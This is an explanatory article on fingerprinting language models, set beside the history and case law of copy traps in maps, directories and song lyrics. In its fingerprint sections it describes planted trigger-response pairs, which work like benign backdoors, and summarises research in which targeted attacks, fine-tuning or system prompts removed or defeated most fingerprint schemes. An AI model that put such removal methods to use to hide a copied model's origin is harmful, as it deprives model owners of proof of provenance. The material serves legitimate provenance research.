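# Robustness of model fingerprints under fine-tuning, distillation and merging

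## What a model fingerprint is and how a match is tested

A model fingerprint is a feature that identifies an AI model or another model made from it. Most recent work concerns language models, which are expensive to train but cheap to copy. A developer who suspects that a rival's product runs on its model can check the product for the fingerprint. But people rarely leave a model as they received it. They train it further, merge it with others or use its answers to train a new one, and any of these can weaken or erase the fingerprint.

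### Weights and their owners

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that define this function. Training sets their values, which are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it or sell access to it. Some developers publish the file under a licence, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it private and sell answers through an API, an interface that takes queries and returns text.

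Owners of both kinds lose track of their models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a public repository for models. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Later that year, the team behind Llama3-V released a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

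A company can build on an undisclosed base model without infringing anyone's rights. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model named Composer 2, and reports followed that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor had access under an authorised commercial partnership. A fingerprint test would have correctly matched the two models even though there was no breach. Many other product companies face the same choice of base, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Moonshot has reason to monitor them because, as Willison notes, its licence requires attribution from large commercial users, including any whose product has more than 100 million monthly active users, and this also applies to derivative works.

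### What later changes do to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of *B* and *A*, called the "rank", is 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

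Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same architecture into one, usually with no further training. In the simplest version, each new weight is an average of the corresponding old ones. Xu and colleagues say merging is appealing because it needs neither a large body of training text nor high-performance computing.

Fine-tuning and merging both start from the original model's weights, so the new weights are the old ones plus a change, or a weighted mix of the old ones and others. Quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits) and pruning (removing weights that seem to contribute little) also start from the original weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The student can start from random weights or from an unrelated model, and the developer may have seen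 only the teacher's answers, bought through an API.

Whether a distilled model counts as "derived" depends on the definition. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review with a large benchmark, counts a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial portion of the source's learned parameters. By that definition, a student trained from fresh weights is independent, however closely its answers imitate the teacher's. The benchmark does include distilled models, and weight comparison identifies them perfectly, but that result cannot apply to a student that never had the teacher's weights. An owner worried about distillation needs a broader definition that covers any model made from the source by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

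### Planted fingerprints, natural fingerprints and watermarks

A planted fingerprint is a mark that the developer trains or edits into a model before release. It is usually a trigger-response pair, which consists of a secret query and an unusual answer that the model has learned to give. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early design that later papers compare against. Its query was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and the answer was the Japanese word for "hedgehog".

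A natural fingerprint is a distinctive feature that ordinary training leaves in a model's weights, in its outputs, or in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. It doesn't reduce the model's performance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* that it also works for models already in circulation, when it is too late to plant a fingerprint. The advantage of a planted fingerprint is that the owner can choose something arbitrary that no other developer would have a reason to reproduce, whereas a natural resemblance may have other explanations, such as shared training data.

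Researchers disagree on what counts as a fingerprint. Xu and colleagues include both planted fingerprints, which they call "invasive", and natural ones, which they call "intrinsic". Shao and colleagues call planted marks "watermarks" and keep "fingerprint" for natural ones. The claim that fingerprinting never harms a model therefore covers planted marks under the first usage but not the second.

The word "watermark" more commonly refers to an output watermark, a statistical pattern in the text a model produces. In one widely used design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a different division after each token, and the software makes the model more likely to choose green ones. Someone with the key can then count the green tokens in a passage and test whether there are more than chance would explain. This helps establish whether a model wrote the passage,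 or whether somebody trained a student model on watermarked answers. *Instructional Fingerprinting* distinguishes both questions from the one it addresses, which is whether somebody fine-tuned a given model from the publisher's. The distinction has since become less clear, because some researchers now train a watermark into a model's answers on a single subject, such as medicine, and use it as a planted fingerprint.

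### A test from start to finish

An owner who plants a set of trigger-response pairs in a model should register the list before release, in a way that establishes the date but keeps the content secret. Otherwise, a claimant could search someone else's model for oddities and then claim them as its own fingerprint. The scheme in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses a hash, a short code computed from the secret, to commit the owner to the secret without disclosing it.

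Later a suspicious service appears. The operator does not publish its weights, so the owner has only black-box access: it can send queries and read the answers. It sends its *n* secret queries, records what comes back and compares each answer with the expected one. The share that match is the fingerprint success rate, or FSR:

$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[M(x_i) = y_i]$$

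Here *x*ᵢ is a query, *y*ᵢ is the expected answer and *M*(*x*ᵢ) is the service's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Seven matches in ten queries give an FSR of 70%.

Schemes differ a good deal in the rules they use to decide whether a given percentage of matches counts as a positive result. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares six planted schemes, each with its own rule. One scheme has eight queries and accepts a single match as proof, while another has ten and requires two. One match is therefore a positive result under the first rule, at an FSR of 12.5%, but a negative one under the second, at 10%.

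Sun and colleagues' scheme shows how a tester can set the threshold for a match. The owner trains the model to state its conclusions to mathematics problems in secret sentence structures, then gives the suspect model 100 ordinary problems and counts how often those structures appear. Unmarked models sometimes use them too. From measurements, Sun and colleagues put the chance rate at no more than 2.95% per answer, which implies at most about three accidental matches in 100. They added a wide safety margin and set the threshold at 22 matches, so that the test would wrongly accuse at most one unrelated model in a thousand. An unaltered marked model scored 98.

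Matches are harder to test on live services. Most services choose each token partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that tests which compare text performed worse as they raised the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness. The problem is worst for reasoning models, because every step of a long answer adds variation. Operators also put hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before each query. In the trials by Sun and colleagues, one scheme with 1,024 pairs failed in eleven of twelve combinations of model and system prompt, although nobody had changed the weights. Testing also uses up the list of pairs. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, advise owners to assume that a query becomes public the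 first time they use it, which is one reason they planted 24,576 pairs in a single model.

Some black-box tests don't need a secret list of questions. Yang and colleagues send the suspect model ordinary questions and record its answers. They then compute the probability that the owner's model and several unrelated public models each assign to every token of those answers. A small neural network trained on such probabilities scores whether the suspect's answers resemble those of the owner's model more than those of the others. The pattern in these probabilities is a natural fingerprint, and it varies less than the wording of any one answer.

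Figures labelled "FSR" are not always comparable between papers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with natural fingerprints, uses the term for the share of models whose family the method identifies correctly. Xu and colleagues also use it for the numerical similarity between two sets of weights.

### When the tester can inspect the weights

With white-box access, the tester has the suspect model's weights. This makes trigger queries easier to run, because the tester can drop the operator's system prompt and always take the most probable token. The tester can also use the weights themselves as evidence.

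*Instructional Fingerprinting* shows why the obvious method, measuring the distance between two sets of weights, fails. The paper compared Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, with fourteen others of the same design. Three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145. Of the eleven true derivatives, seven were closer than 10, but three were between 82 and 94, and heavy fine-tuning had moved one, Llemma, to 189, further from Llama 2 7B than any of the unrelated models.

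Better white-box tests use properties of the weights that later training barely changes. Shao and colleagues tested eight natural-fingerprint methods on 149 models derived from seven base models. They report each method's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen derivative above a randomly chosen independent model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Two methods that read the weights directly reached 0.994 and 0.995, while the best of four black-box methods reached 0.712.

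That gap has since narrowed, though more for some models than others. Yang and colleagues compared their probability method with older ones while holding false accusations to 3%. For five of six source models, it detected between 87% and 100% of the derivatives, about as many as a leading weight-based test. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 54%, while the weight-based test detected 90%. An owner limited to queries can now often detect derivatives, but cannot count on doing so for a given source model.

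### Five criteria, and a conflict between two of them

Researchers have largely agreed on five criteria for a good fingerprint, which *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists with their alternative names. Harmlessness means that the fingerprint leaves the model as capable as before, which researchers check by comparing benchmark scores. Effectiveness means that the test succeeds on a marked model that nobody has altered. This criterion is easy to meet, and every method compared in *EverTracer* (2025) scored at least 90%.

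Reliability means that the test stays negative on models not derived from the source. A positive result on such a model is a false match. *CTCC* (2025) also measures a related failure, which is how often a marked model gives its secret answer to ordinary queries or to queries that merely resemble a trigger. Robustness means that the test still succeeds after changes to the model, the text around the query or the sampling. Stealth means that outsiders cannot easily pick out the queries or the mark. The hedgehog query is easy to pick out because no customer would type anything like it.

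Choosing a rule for what counts as a match involves a trade-off between robustness and reliability. One of the trigger queries in Nasery and colleagues' study of adversarial robustness asks about the main function of a bougainvillea's thorny branch, and the planted answer is the single word "Every". A strict rule accepts only answers that begin with that word. If someone fine-tunes the fingerprinted model into a polite assistant that answers "Good question! Every part of the plant", the strict rule misses the fingerprint even though it is intact. A looser rule that accepts the word anywhere in the answer catches this match, but it also falsely matches an unrelated model that happens to write that thorns grow at nearly every joint.

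Rarer answers ease this conflict and improve reliability, but they can make the fingerprint less harmless. In their work on scaling, Nasery and colleagues found that a model's benchmark scores fell when they taught it very improbable answers to natural-sounding questions. Choosing the queries involves a similar trade-off. *FPEdit* (2025) argues that broader activation would bring more unintended matches, so its scheme requires the exact trigger and does not try to respond to paraphrases.

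### Ordinary change and deliberate removal

"Robustness" also covers two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a mark survives the changes people typically make to models. Most people who alter a model do so for reasons unrelated to the mark, and they may not know it exists. A bank fine-tunes the model on customer letters, a hobbyist merges it with one that writes better fiction, or an app developer quantizes it to fit on a phone. Xu and colleagues warn that routine fine-tuning can still weaken or erase a mark. Researchers can test for this by fine-tuning marked models on common datasets or merging them with common recipes, then measuring the FSR. They can also collect derivatives from public repositories, as Shao and colleagues did.

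Someone who deliberately tries to remove a fingerprint suspects that it exists, chooses methods to defeat it and will accept some loss of model quality. Robustness to deliberate removal must be judged by the worst case, since a scheme that withstands several attacks may still fail against another. It also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who understands their general method but has neither the secret sentence structures nor the test questions. Nasery and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but no other model of equal quality, since anyone who had one would gain little by copying. They observe that published claims of robustness rested mostly on mild tests, such as fine-tuning on a standard dataset or varying the system prompt. When they attacked ten schemes with methods fitted to each design, most of the schemes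 stopped working.

Xu and colleagues list merging among the attacks on fingerprints, but most people who merge models just want a better model. If a paper reports that a fingerprint survived merging with an off-the-shelf recipe, that is evidence that it survives ordinary merging, but much weaker evidence that it would survive an attacker who can choose the partner model and the proportions.

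## Copy traps in maps, directories and lyrics, and how courts treated them

Publishers of maps, directories and dictionaries planted copy traps in their work long before anyone fingerprinted a language model. Reference works cost a lot to compile and little to copy, and two honest compilers who cover the same streets or words should produce much the same content. Matching facts alone therefore don't show whether a rival copied them. A copy trap can show this because it is a false or arbitrary detail, such as a street that does not exist, which a rival surveying the ground or using public records would have no reason to include.

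A publisher can detect copying by finding its trap in a rival's product. To win a lawsuit, it must also prove the copying in court and show that the copying violated a right it holds. American courts have been deciding such cases since the nineteenth century and have seldom doubted the proof of copying. Publishers have mostly lost because they had no right in the material the rival took.

### How publishers set traps

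A trap has to be false without harming the people who use the work. Street map publishers favour details too small to mislead drivers. In *Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Amsterdam* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that one company's traps were mainly little dead ends its cartographers had invented. Directory publishers add a few subscribers who do not exist or give real people the wrong middle initial.

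Some dictionaries and encyclopedias contain invented entries. *As a Matter of Fact* (Kett, 2021), a law review comment on such entries, describes the case of "esquivalience", which the *New Oxford American Dictionary* defined as the wilful avoidance of official responsibilities. In 2005, rumours spread that the dictionary contained an invented word beginning with "e". An investigator went through all 3,128 entries under that letter, picked six candidates and sent them to nine lexicographers, seven of whom chose the right one. The editor-in-chief admitted that her team had planted the word to track copying, and it later appeared on Dictionary.com. The best-known false encyclopedia entry is the biography of Lillian Virginia Mountweazel in the 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia*. It described a fountain designer and photographer from Bangs, Ohio, who died in an explosion while working for a magazine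 called *Combustibles*. Some people now call any such entry a "mountweazel".

Fictitious entries can also be mistakes or jokes. A Webster's dictionary once listed "Dord" as a word for density because someone misread a slip that said "D or d". Michigan's 1979 highway map included the invented towns of Beatosu and Goblu, which referred to a university sports rivalry. Any of these can expose a copier if the publisher can show where the entry began. A publisher that finds its own trap in a rival's book can be fairly sure where the entry came from, but not whether the rival took it directly, because it may have passed through other books first. The lexicographer James Murray complained in 1880 that dictionaries and encyclopedias copied one another without checking, passing blunders from one to the next.

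A made-up entry can also become true. In 1925 Otto G. Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the General Drafting Company scrambled their initials to make "Agloe", and put a town by that name in the western Catskills on their map of New York State. A few years later they saw Agloe on a Rand McNally map and threatened to sue. Rand McNally replied that the place was real, because county records showed an Agloe General Store there. The store's owners had taken the name from another map, given out by an Esso petrol station. The trap had produced a false match, because the name had passed from a map to a shop and then into a public record, where an honest compiler could find it. Kett expects courts would treat such an entry as a fact, though she found no case on the point.

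### Shared errors as evidence

A publisher that has set no traps can use its own mistakes as evidence of copying. People who compile a work independently make different mistakes, so a rival who has many of the same ones has probably copied. Suppose two independently compiled directories list the same 60,000 people and each get one entry in a hundred wrong. By chance, about six entries would be wrong in both (60,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), and in most of those six the errors would differ. The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. If a shop's sign misspells its name, two honest canvassers may both write down the misspelling.

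Both sides of this argument appeared in an early case, *Chicago Dollar Directory Co. v. Chicago Directory Co.* In March 1895 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a defendant from acting until the court has fully heard the case. The plaintiff employed 250 to 300 people to canvass Chicago for its annual business directory. The defendants were about to publish their own directory, with about 60,000 names, and the plaintiff showed that it repeated 67 of the plaintiff's errors.

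The defendants' manager swore that he had used the plaintiff's book only to check his own canvassers' findings, and that the errors had slipped in in the process. Three canvassers swore that they remembered collecting sixteen of the disputed names in person. They said people had sometimes given them the name in the very form that the plaintiff called an error. The defendants' lawyers added that the 67 names were about one in a thousand and appeared on only 52 of more than 800 pages. The plaintiff's lawyers argued that shared errors created a presumption that the whole book was copied, so the defendants had to show which parts were not.

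The trial court banned the entire directory except the list of saloons, which the defendants had taken from licence records at city hall. The appeal court let the order stand. It declined to discuss the evidence because that might prejudice the final hearing, so it did not endorse the presumption that the plaintiff's lawyers had urged. There was also evidence besides the errors. On one surviving sheet of the defendants' manuscript, 20 of the 22 names were in the same handwriting, which is odd if a team of canvassers had collected them. Most of the manuscript had disappeared days before the plaintiff sued.

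Later courts made the argument more explicitly. Kett quotes *General Drafting Co. v. Andrews* (1930), in which sixteen shared errors left the court with "practically no doubt" that a mapmaker had done more than check his work against the plaintiff's. She also cites the standard treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, which reports that courts regard shared errors as the strongest evidence of copying. The treatise also warns that such errors are often too slight to amount to infringement, or consist only of facts that copyright does not protect.

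### Planted initials, and a plaintiff with a right

When a deliberately planted error appears in another publisher's work, there are few innocent explanations, especially if the errors form a message. Rockford Map Publishers made plat maps, which show the boundaries and owner of each parcel of land in a county. On its maps of four townships in Ford County, Illinois, it gave some landowners false middle initials, which spelled "Rockford Map Inc." from top to bottom on each map. An honest researcher might get a few initials wrong, but not in an order that spells another company's name. Directory Service, a competitor, printed 54 of the 56 false initials.

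In *Rockford Map Publishers, Inc. v. Directory Service Co. of Colorado, Inc.* (1985), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit described how false initials from Rockford's maps ended up in Directory Service's. Directory Service had enlarged Rockford's maps and given them to a local resident as worksheets. She compared them with the county's title records, ticking correct parcels in green and writing over incorrect ones in red. This took her about 75 hours, while Rockford had spent 14 hours on its latest update. Nearly all the false initials survived, which shows that a copier can check the material extensively and still miss details that hardly matter to the product.

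The initials proved copying, but Rockford's copyright covered the way it had arranged public land records on a map. Directory Service argued that 14 hours of work was too little to earn a copyright. The court answered that copyright protects the work regardless of the effort behind it, noting that Mozart could have written a piano concerto in that time. It upheld the judgment for Rockford. The trial court had banned further publication of the infringing maps and awarded $250 in statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss, and about $22,000 in legal fees. The ruling also settled many suits between the two companies over other counties. The Supreme Court declined to review it.

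### Four invented subscribers

Six years later, a publisher with equally clear proof lost. Rural Telephone Service was the monopoly telephone company for part of northwest Kansas, and the state required it to publish a directory. Feist Publications produced a larger directory covering eleven companies' areas, and ten licensed their listings to it. Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway.

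Feist discarded Rural's listings outside its own area and hired people to investigate the remaining 4,935. As a result, most of its entries included a street address that Rural's lacked. But 1,309 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's, including four for subscribers whom Rural had invented to detect copying, which no investigation could have confirmed.

Two lower courts ruled for Rural. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), although it had no doubt that Feist had copied. It held that a plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. A part is original if the author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Facts do not qualify because nobody creates them. A collection of facts can qualify if its compiler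 selected or arranged them creatively, but the protection is thin, since others may still take the facts and arrange them differently. Rural had listed every subscriber's name, town and number in alphabetical order, which involved no creativity.

Before *Feist*, some courts had protected directories as a reward for the labour of compiling them, a theory known as "sweat of the brow". The Supreme Court rejected that theory, along with the idea that a second compiler must start from scratch. This makes *Rockford Map* harder to rely on. The court in *Wilson v. Brennan* still cited it later for the rule that mapmakers may not use a competitor's map as a template and then edit it. But Directory Service had redrawn the ownership information on a plain square grid, without Rockford's topographical features, and after *Feist* it could have argued that it took the facts but not the arrangement.

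The justices mentioned the four invented subscribers only once and did not consider whether Rural might own the entries it had made up, even though it did not own the real ones.

### Whether a publisher can own a false fact

*Feist* denies copyright protection to facts because nobody creates them, so a trap, which is invented, can arguably be protected. The made-up biography of Lillian Mountweazel, for example, would be ordinary fiction if it appeared in a magazine.

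The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected this argument in *Nester's Map & Guide Corp. v. Hagstrom Map Co.* (1992). Nester's published a guide that told New York taxi drivers which building numbers lay near which cross streets, and it included some obscure or wrong listings to catch copiers. Most of the building numbers were approximate, partly for the same purpose and partly because round figures are easier to remember. Hagstrom published a competing guide and conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it had copied the address section.

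The court reasoned that if false facts counted as fiction, nobody could safely copy true ones, since any of them might turn out to be a trap. A publisher could then stop others from copying a whole body of free information by adding false entries to it. Under a doctrine called copyright estoppel or factual estoppel, an author who presents something as fact cannot later claim the stronger protection given to fiction. A trap must be presented as fact to work, so it loses its protection as an invention.

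Courts apply the doctrine even to claims that almost nobody believes. In *Easterbrook on Copyright*, Picker discusses *Nash v. CBS*, a 1990 case about a writer who claimed that the FBI had shot the wrong man and the gangster John Dillinger had survived. Although no historian agreed, the writer had presented this as history, so CBS was free to use the idea in a drama. Picker contrasts the case with a quiz book about the comedy series *Seinfeld*. Everyone can agree on the "facts" of the show, but its creators own them because they presented them as fiction.

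Courts have not applied the rule uniformly. Kett describes a 1980 decision that applied it only after finding that the defendant had reasonably relied on the claim of truth. If reasonable reliance is required, a copier's position is less clear once the public knows that an entry is false, as happened with "esquivalience". In an older case, *De Acosta v. Brown*, the court protected a suitor whom a screenwriter had invented for a film about Clara Barton, the founder of the American Red Cross, without considering whether the writer had presented the story as true.

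Nester's still won on the address section. The guide's author had chosen the cross streets he thought most useful to drivers and assigned approximate numbers to them according to a plan. The court held that this selection was creative and that Hagstrom had infringed the copyright in it. Hagstrom objected that it had taken less than half, since Nester's guide had 920 addresses and its own had 422. The court answered that nearly everything in Hagstrom's address section came from Nester's, and that the shorter list depended entirely on Nester's choices.

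The distances in the guide's table of out-of-town fares were also inexact, but only because the author had measured them on a map with a ruler. The court treated them as facts, and in any case Hagstrom had not copied them. Approximate figures could contribute to a copyright if the author had chosen them according to a plan, but not if they resulted from rough measurement.

### 81 traps and a judgment for the copier

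In the case of Alexandria Drafting Company (ADC), the court applied the same reasoning but reached a different result. ADC had over 120 employees and had spent more than $500,000 on its map books of the Philadelphia region, which contained about 200 trap streets. The defendant, Andrew Amsterdam, owned Franklin Maps, a local firm with six employees. In 1993 Franklin published its first atlas of the region, which covered 34,000 streets and cost about half as much to produce as ADC's books.

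ADC did not notice the copying at first. Its chief of data research spent two days studying Franklin's maps that year, but he was judging them as competition. ADC found the traps later with the help of Kenneth Easterday, who had done much of the copying and had headed Franklin's drafting department during work on the atlas. He left in June 1994 for a job at ADC, which eventually had him search Franklin's products for similarities. He said in court that he had traced some of ADC's maps on a light table and copied others freehand. He believed that Amsterdam had allowed this as long as he first confirmed the information in another source or by driving to the place.

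Easterday found only four traps in the 1993 atlas, but he counted 804 similarities in the alignment of roads and the position of symbols (ADC later dropped two of these similarities). The rule about confirming everything probably explains the difference. Driving to a street will reveal that it does not exist, but not that the map tilts a real street by a few degrees. The 1995 edition contained 29 traps, and Amsterdam blamed the increase on Easterday's careless updating. Three earlier maps had 24, 18 and 6 traps, which Amsterdam attributed to another employee, whom he had fired after realising that the employee was copying an ADC map. In all, ADC's traps appeared 81 times in five Franklin products, some of them more than once.

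The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania heard the case without a jury. Amsterdam admitted that his staff must have copied, and the judge, Robert Gawthrop, wrote that the traps put the matter "beyond cavil". He then considered whether ADC owned any of what Franklin had taken.

Citing *Nester's*, the judge treated the trap streets as false facts, which copyright does not protect. Nobody can copyright a street name, real or invented, and whether a road exists is a question of fact even when the map is wrong. The judge also treated the position of a symbol for a school or a police station as a fact.

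In ADC, the judge also considered the alignments. When a new housing estate joins the road network by a single street, a draughtsman working from a tax map cannot place the estate with complete accuracy. Two people working separately would almost never tilt it in exactly the same way, so an identical tilt is strong evidence of copying. But the draughtsman had been trying to reproduce the tax map exactly, and the tilt came from a slip of the pencil. The judge concluded that any creativity in the tilt was inadvertent and that copyright did not cover it, so the lack of deliberate choice that made it good evidence also left it without an author.

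The remaining item was a list of street names for an area where the streets were too small to label. ADC had numbered eighteen of the streets and printed their names alongside. Franklin's list kept the same order but switched the last two. The judge accepted that the order was original, but he compared the copying to taking one undistinguished sentence from a book and ruled for Franklin. He acknowledged that such thin protection might discourage companies from paying to compile maps at all.

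By then Franklin had removed every ADC trap street from its printing negatives. It left the alignments unchanged, because Amsterdam considered them facts and did not know how to make them different. Anyone who searched later editions for trap streets would have found none, although the copied alignments were still there.

Kett reports that the court withdrew and vacated the opinion on 25 June 1998. According to a brief in a later case, the parties had settled and could not discuss the terms. The opinion is therefore not a precedent, and ADC may have received something from the settlement. The court in *Nester's* had already reached the same conclusion about false facts, so that conclusion does not depend on this opinion alone.

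### A settlement based on style

In Britain, Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, obtained £20 million from the AA, a motoring organisation, without using traps. It sent its first formal letter in October 1996, and the AA settled in 2001. In *AA copyright breach settlement (FOI231143)* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, Ordnance Survey explains that it compared the AA's maps with its own and found cartographic styling unique to Ordnance Survey. The litigation papers called this process "fingerprinting". The reply also quotes an earlier press statement in which the agency said it does not plant mistakes because they would mislead its customers.

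Unlike traps and accidental errors, style is a creative choice that can both help to prove copying and form part of what the publisher owns. The Pennsylvania judge, who refused to protect ADC's street alignments, still listed line thickness and colour scheme among the creative choices that make a map as a whole eligible for copyright. However, an old US Supreme Court ruling leaves the individual signs and keys on a map free for anyone to use. The AA settled, so it is unknown how far style alone would have supported Ordnance Survey's case in a British court.

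### Genius and the apostrophes

The website Genius publishes song lyrics that music fans have transcribed. Google shows lyrics in a box on its search page. *How Does That Song Go Again*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, recounts that Genius noticed that some of Google's lyrics matched its own versions character for character. People who transcribe the same song will mostly write the same words, so Genius marked its lyrics with a fixed pattern of straight and curly apostrophes. Readers would not notice the pattern, and an independent transcriber would have no reason to reproduce it.

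Genius then sued Google and LyricFind, which licensed lyrics to Google, alleging that LyricFind had copied the transcriptions and passed them on. If so, the pattern in Google's box would show where the text came from but not that Google had taken it. The technology site Techdirt, in *Judge Tosses Out Genius' Laughable Lawsuit Against Google Over Licensed Lyric Copying*, argued that the evidence did not support the accusation against Google, and that many sites license the same lyrics. No court settled the question, because the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case at the outset, and at that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true.

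Genius could not sue for copyright infringement because it does not hold the copyright in the lyrics, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022). It displays them under licence from music publishers. Genius instead claimed under state law that the defendants had broken its terms of service, which prohibit commercial copying, and had competed unfairly. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court had offered some encouragement for the unfair competition claim by quoting a treatise that said such law might sometimes protect the fruits of research.

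The obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces certain state laws. Section 301 of the Copyright Act bars state claims that are equivalent to copyright. In March 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC*, applied a two-part test, asking whether the claim concerned the kind of work that copyright covers and whether the right Genius asserted was equivalent to one that copyright grants.

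Genius argued that its transcriptions were not the kind of work section 301 covers, because they were too unoriginal for copyright. The court said this made no difference. Lyrics are literary works, and section 301 prevents states from protecting such works even when they are too unoriginal for federal protection, because Congress meant some material to be free for anyone to use.

On equivalence, Genius argued that a contract differs from copyright because it requires agreement and binds only the people who agreed. The court looked instead at what the contract forbade. The terms Genius invoked prohibited copying and distribution, which copyright law already governs, so the claim was in substance a copyright claim. The unfair competition claim failed in the same way. Genius alleged bad faith, but the court treated that as a matter of the defendants' state of mind, which does not change the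 nature of a claim. Genius also alleged deception, but the alleged concealment came after the copying, and LyricFind did not need to deceive anyone to get lyrics from a public website.

State claims sometimes survive this test. In *Nester's*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York declined to dismiss the taxi guide publisher's state claims as preempted, because they alleged that Hagstrom had misled the public into buying the wrong guide, which is a different wrong from copying. A narrow exception also exists for "hot news", time-sensitive information that a competitor takes at once. Genius could not use this exception because it alleged copying eleven days after publication and had not shown that lyrics are time-sensitive.

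The decision has limited reach because it is a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and the judges confined it to the facts that Genius had pleaded. The Tenth Circuit, by contrast, has held that the element of bad faith saves an unfair competition claim. According to Complete Music Update, Genius told the Supreme Court in its petition that at least five federal appeal courts disagreed with the ruling on contracts and only one agreed.

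The Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, for her opinion, and she advised against taking the case. The Court then denied the petition, according to the docket on Certpool. A denial is not a ruling on the merits, so federal appeal courts remain free to disagree about whether a website can enforce a promise not to copy material the site does not own.

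## Planted fingerprints after fine-tuning

Rockford's false initials survived because the copier's work didn't depend on them, and developers hope a planted fingerprint will survive fine-tuning for the same reason. Fine-tuning changes a model to fit the new training data, which do not include the secret query. Survival depends on how firmly the developer planted the fingerprint, how strange the planted answer is and how much training follows. Published test results conflict, sometimes for the same fingerprint in the same base model.

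### How training plants a pair

The developer starts with a finished model and a short list of pairs. Software feeds a secret query *x* to the model and reads off the probability of the planted answer *y*, which is tiny at first. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect that probability, and moves the weights a little in the direction that raises it. It repeats this until the planted answer is the most probable one. For *M* pairs and weights *θ*, the training objective is

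$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each term is the "loss" on one pair. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9, and an answer with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1. The less likely the planted answer is to begin with, the more the weights have to change.

A model trained only on odd pairs soon gets worse at everything else, so developers mix in ordinary examples. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* combined ten pairs with fifty ordinary instructions, and training took less than a minute for a model with 13 billion weights. Nasery and colleagues also blend the weights after every step, using one quarter of the new value and three quarters of the original.

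The objective above scores only the answer. In exploratory tests, *Instructional Fingerprinting* found that this damaged the model less, and made the fingerprint last longer, than training the model to predict the query as well. The suggested reason is that the first few tokens of a query also occur in other text, so later training can overwrite what the model learned about them, whereas the complete query occurs nowhere else.

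### Why later training may leave the pair alone

Fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on other data. Nothing in it tests the secret pair, so the pair weakens only as a side effect. Basic calculus gives the approximate size of that effect. If *η* is the learning rate (the size of each step), one step of fine-tuning changes the loss on the pair by

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{pair}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{pair}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{new data}}$$

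The product on the right compares two gradients. If they involve different weights or point in unrelated directions, the product is close to zero and the loss on the pair barely changes. If they point in opposite directions, the loss rises and the model begins to forget the pair. A string of random tokens produces activations unlike those of any real question, so the product should be small. A natural question about proteins shares much of its computation with a customer's questions about biology, so training on the customer's questions can push the fingerprint response back towards the ordinary answer.

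Nasery and colleagues offer this overlap as a hypothesis, and some of their results fit it. Fingerprints with random tokens as queries lasted longer than those with English sentences as queries and equally random answers. They also compared fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of 52,000 general instructions with answers, and on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems four times as large. MathInstruct erased fewer fingerprints, which they attribute to its prompts being less like the English sentences they had used as queries.

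However, using rare queries does not guarantee that a fingerprint survives fine-tuning. *FPEdit* tests an older scheme called UTF, which builds its queries from tokens that rarely appeared in the model's original training. Such queries should overlap with ordinary data even less than random strings do. After full fine-tuning, UTF still scored 100% on Llama 2 7B but 0% on three other models.

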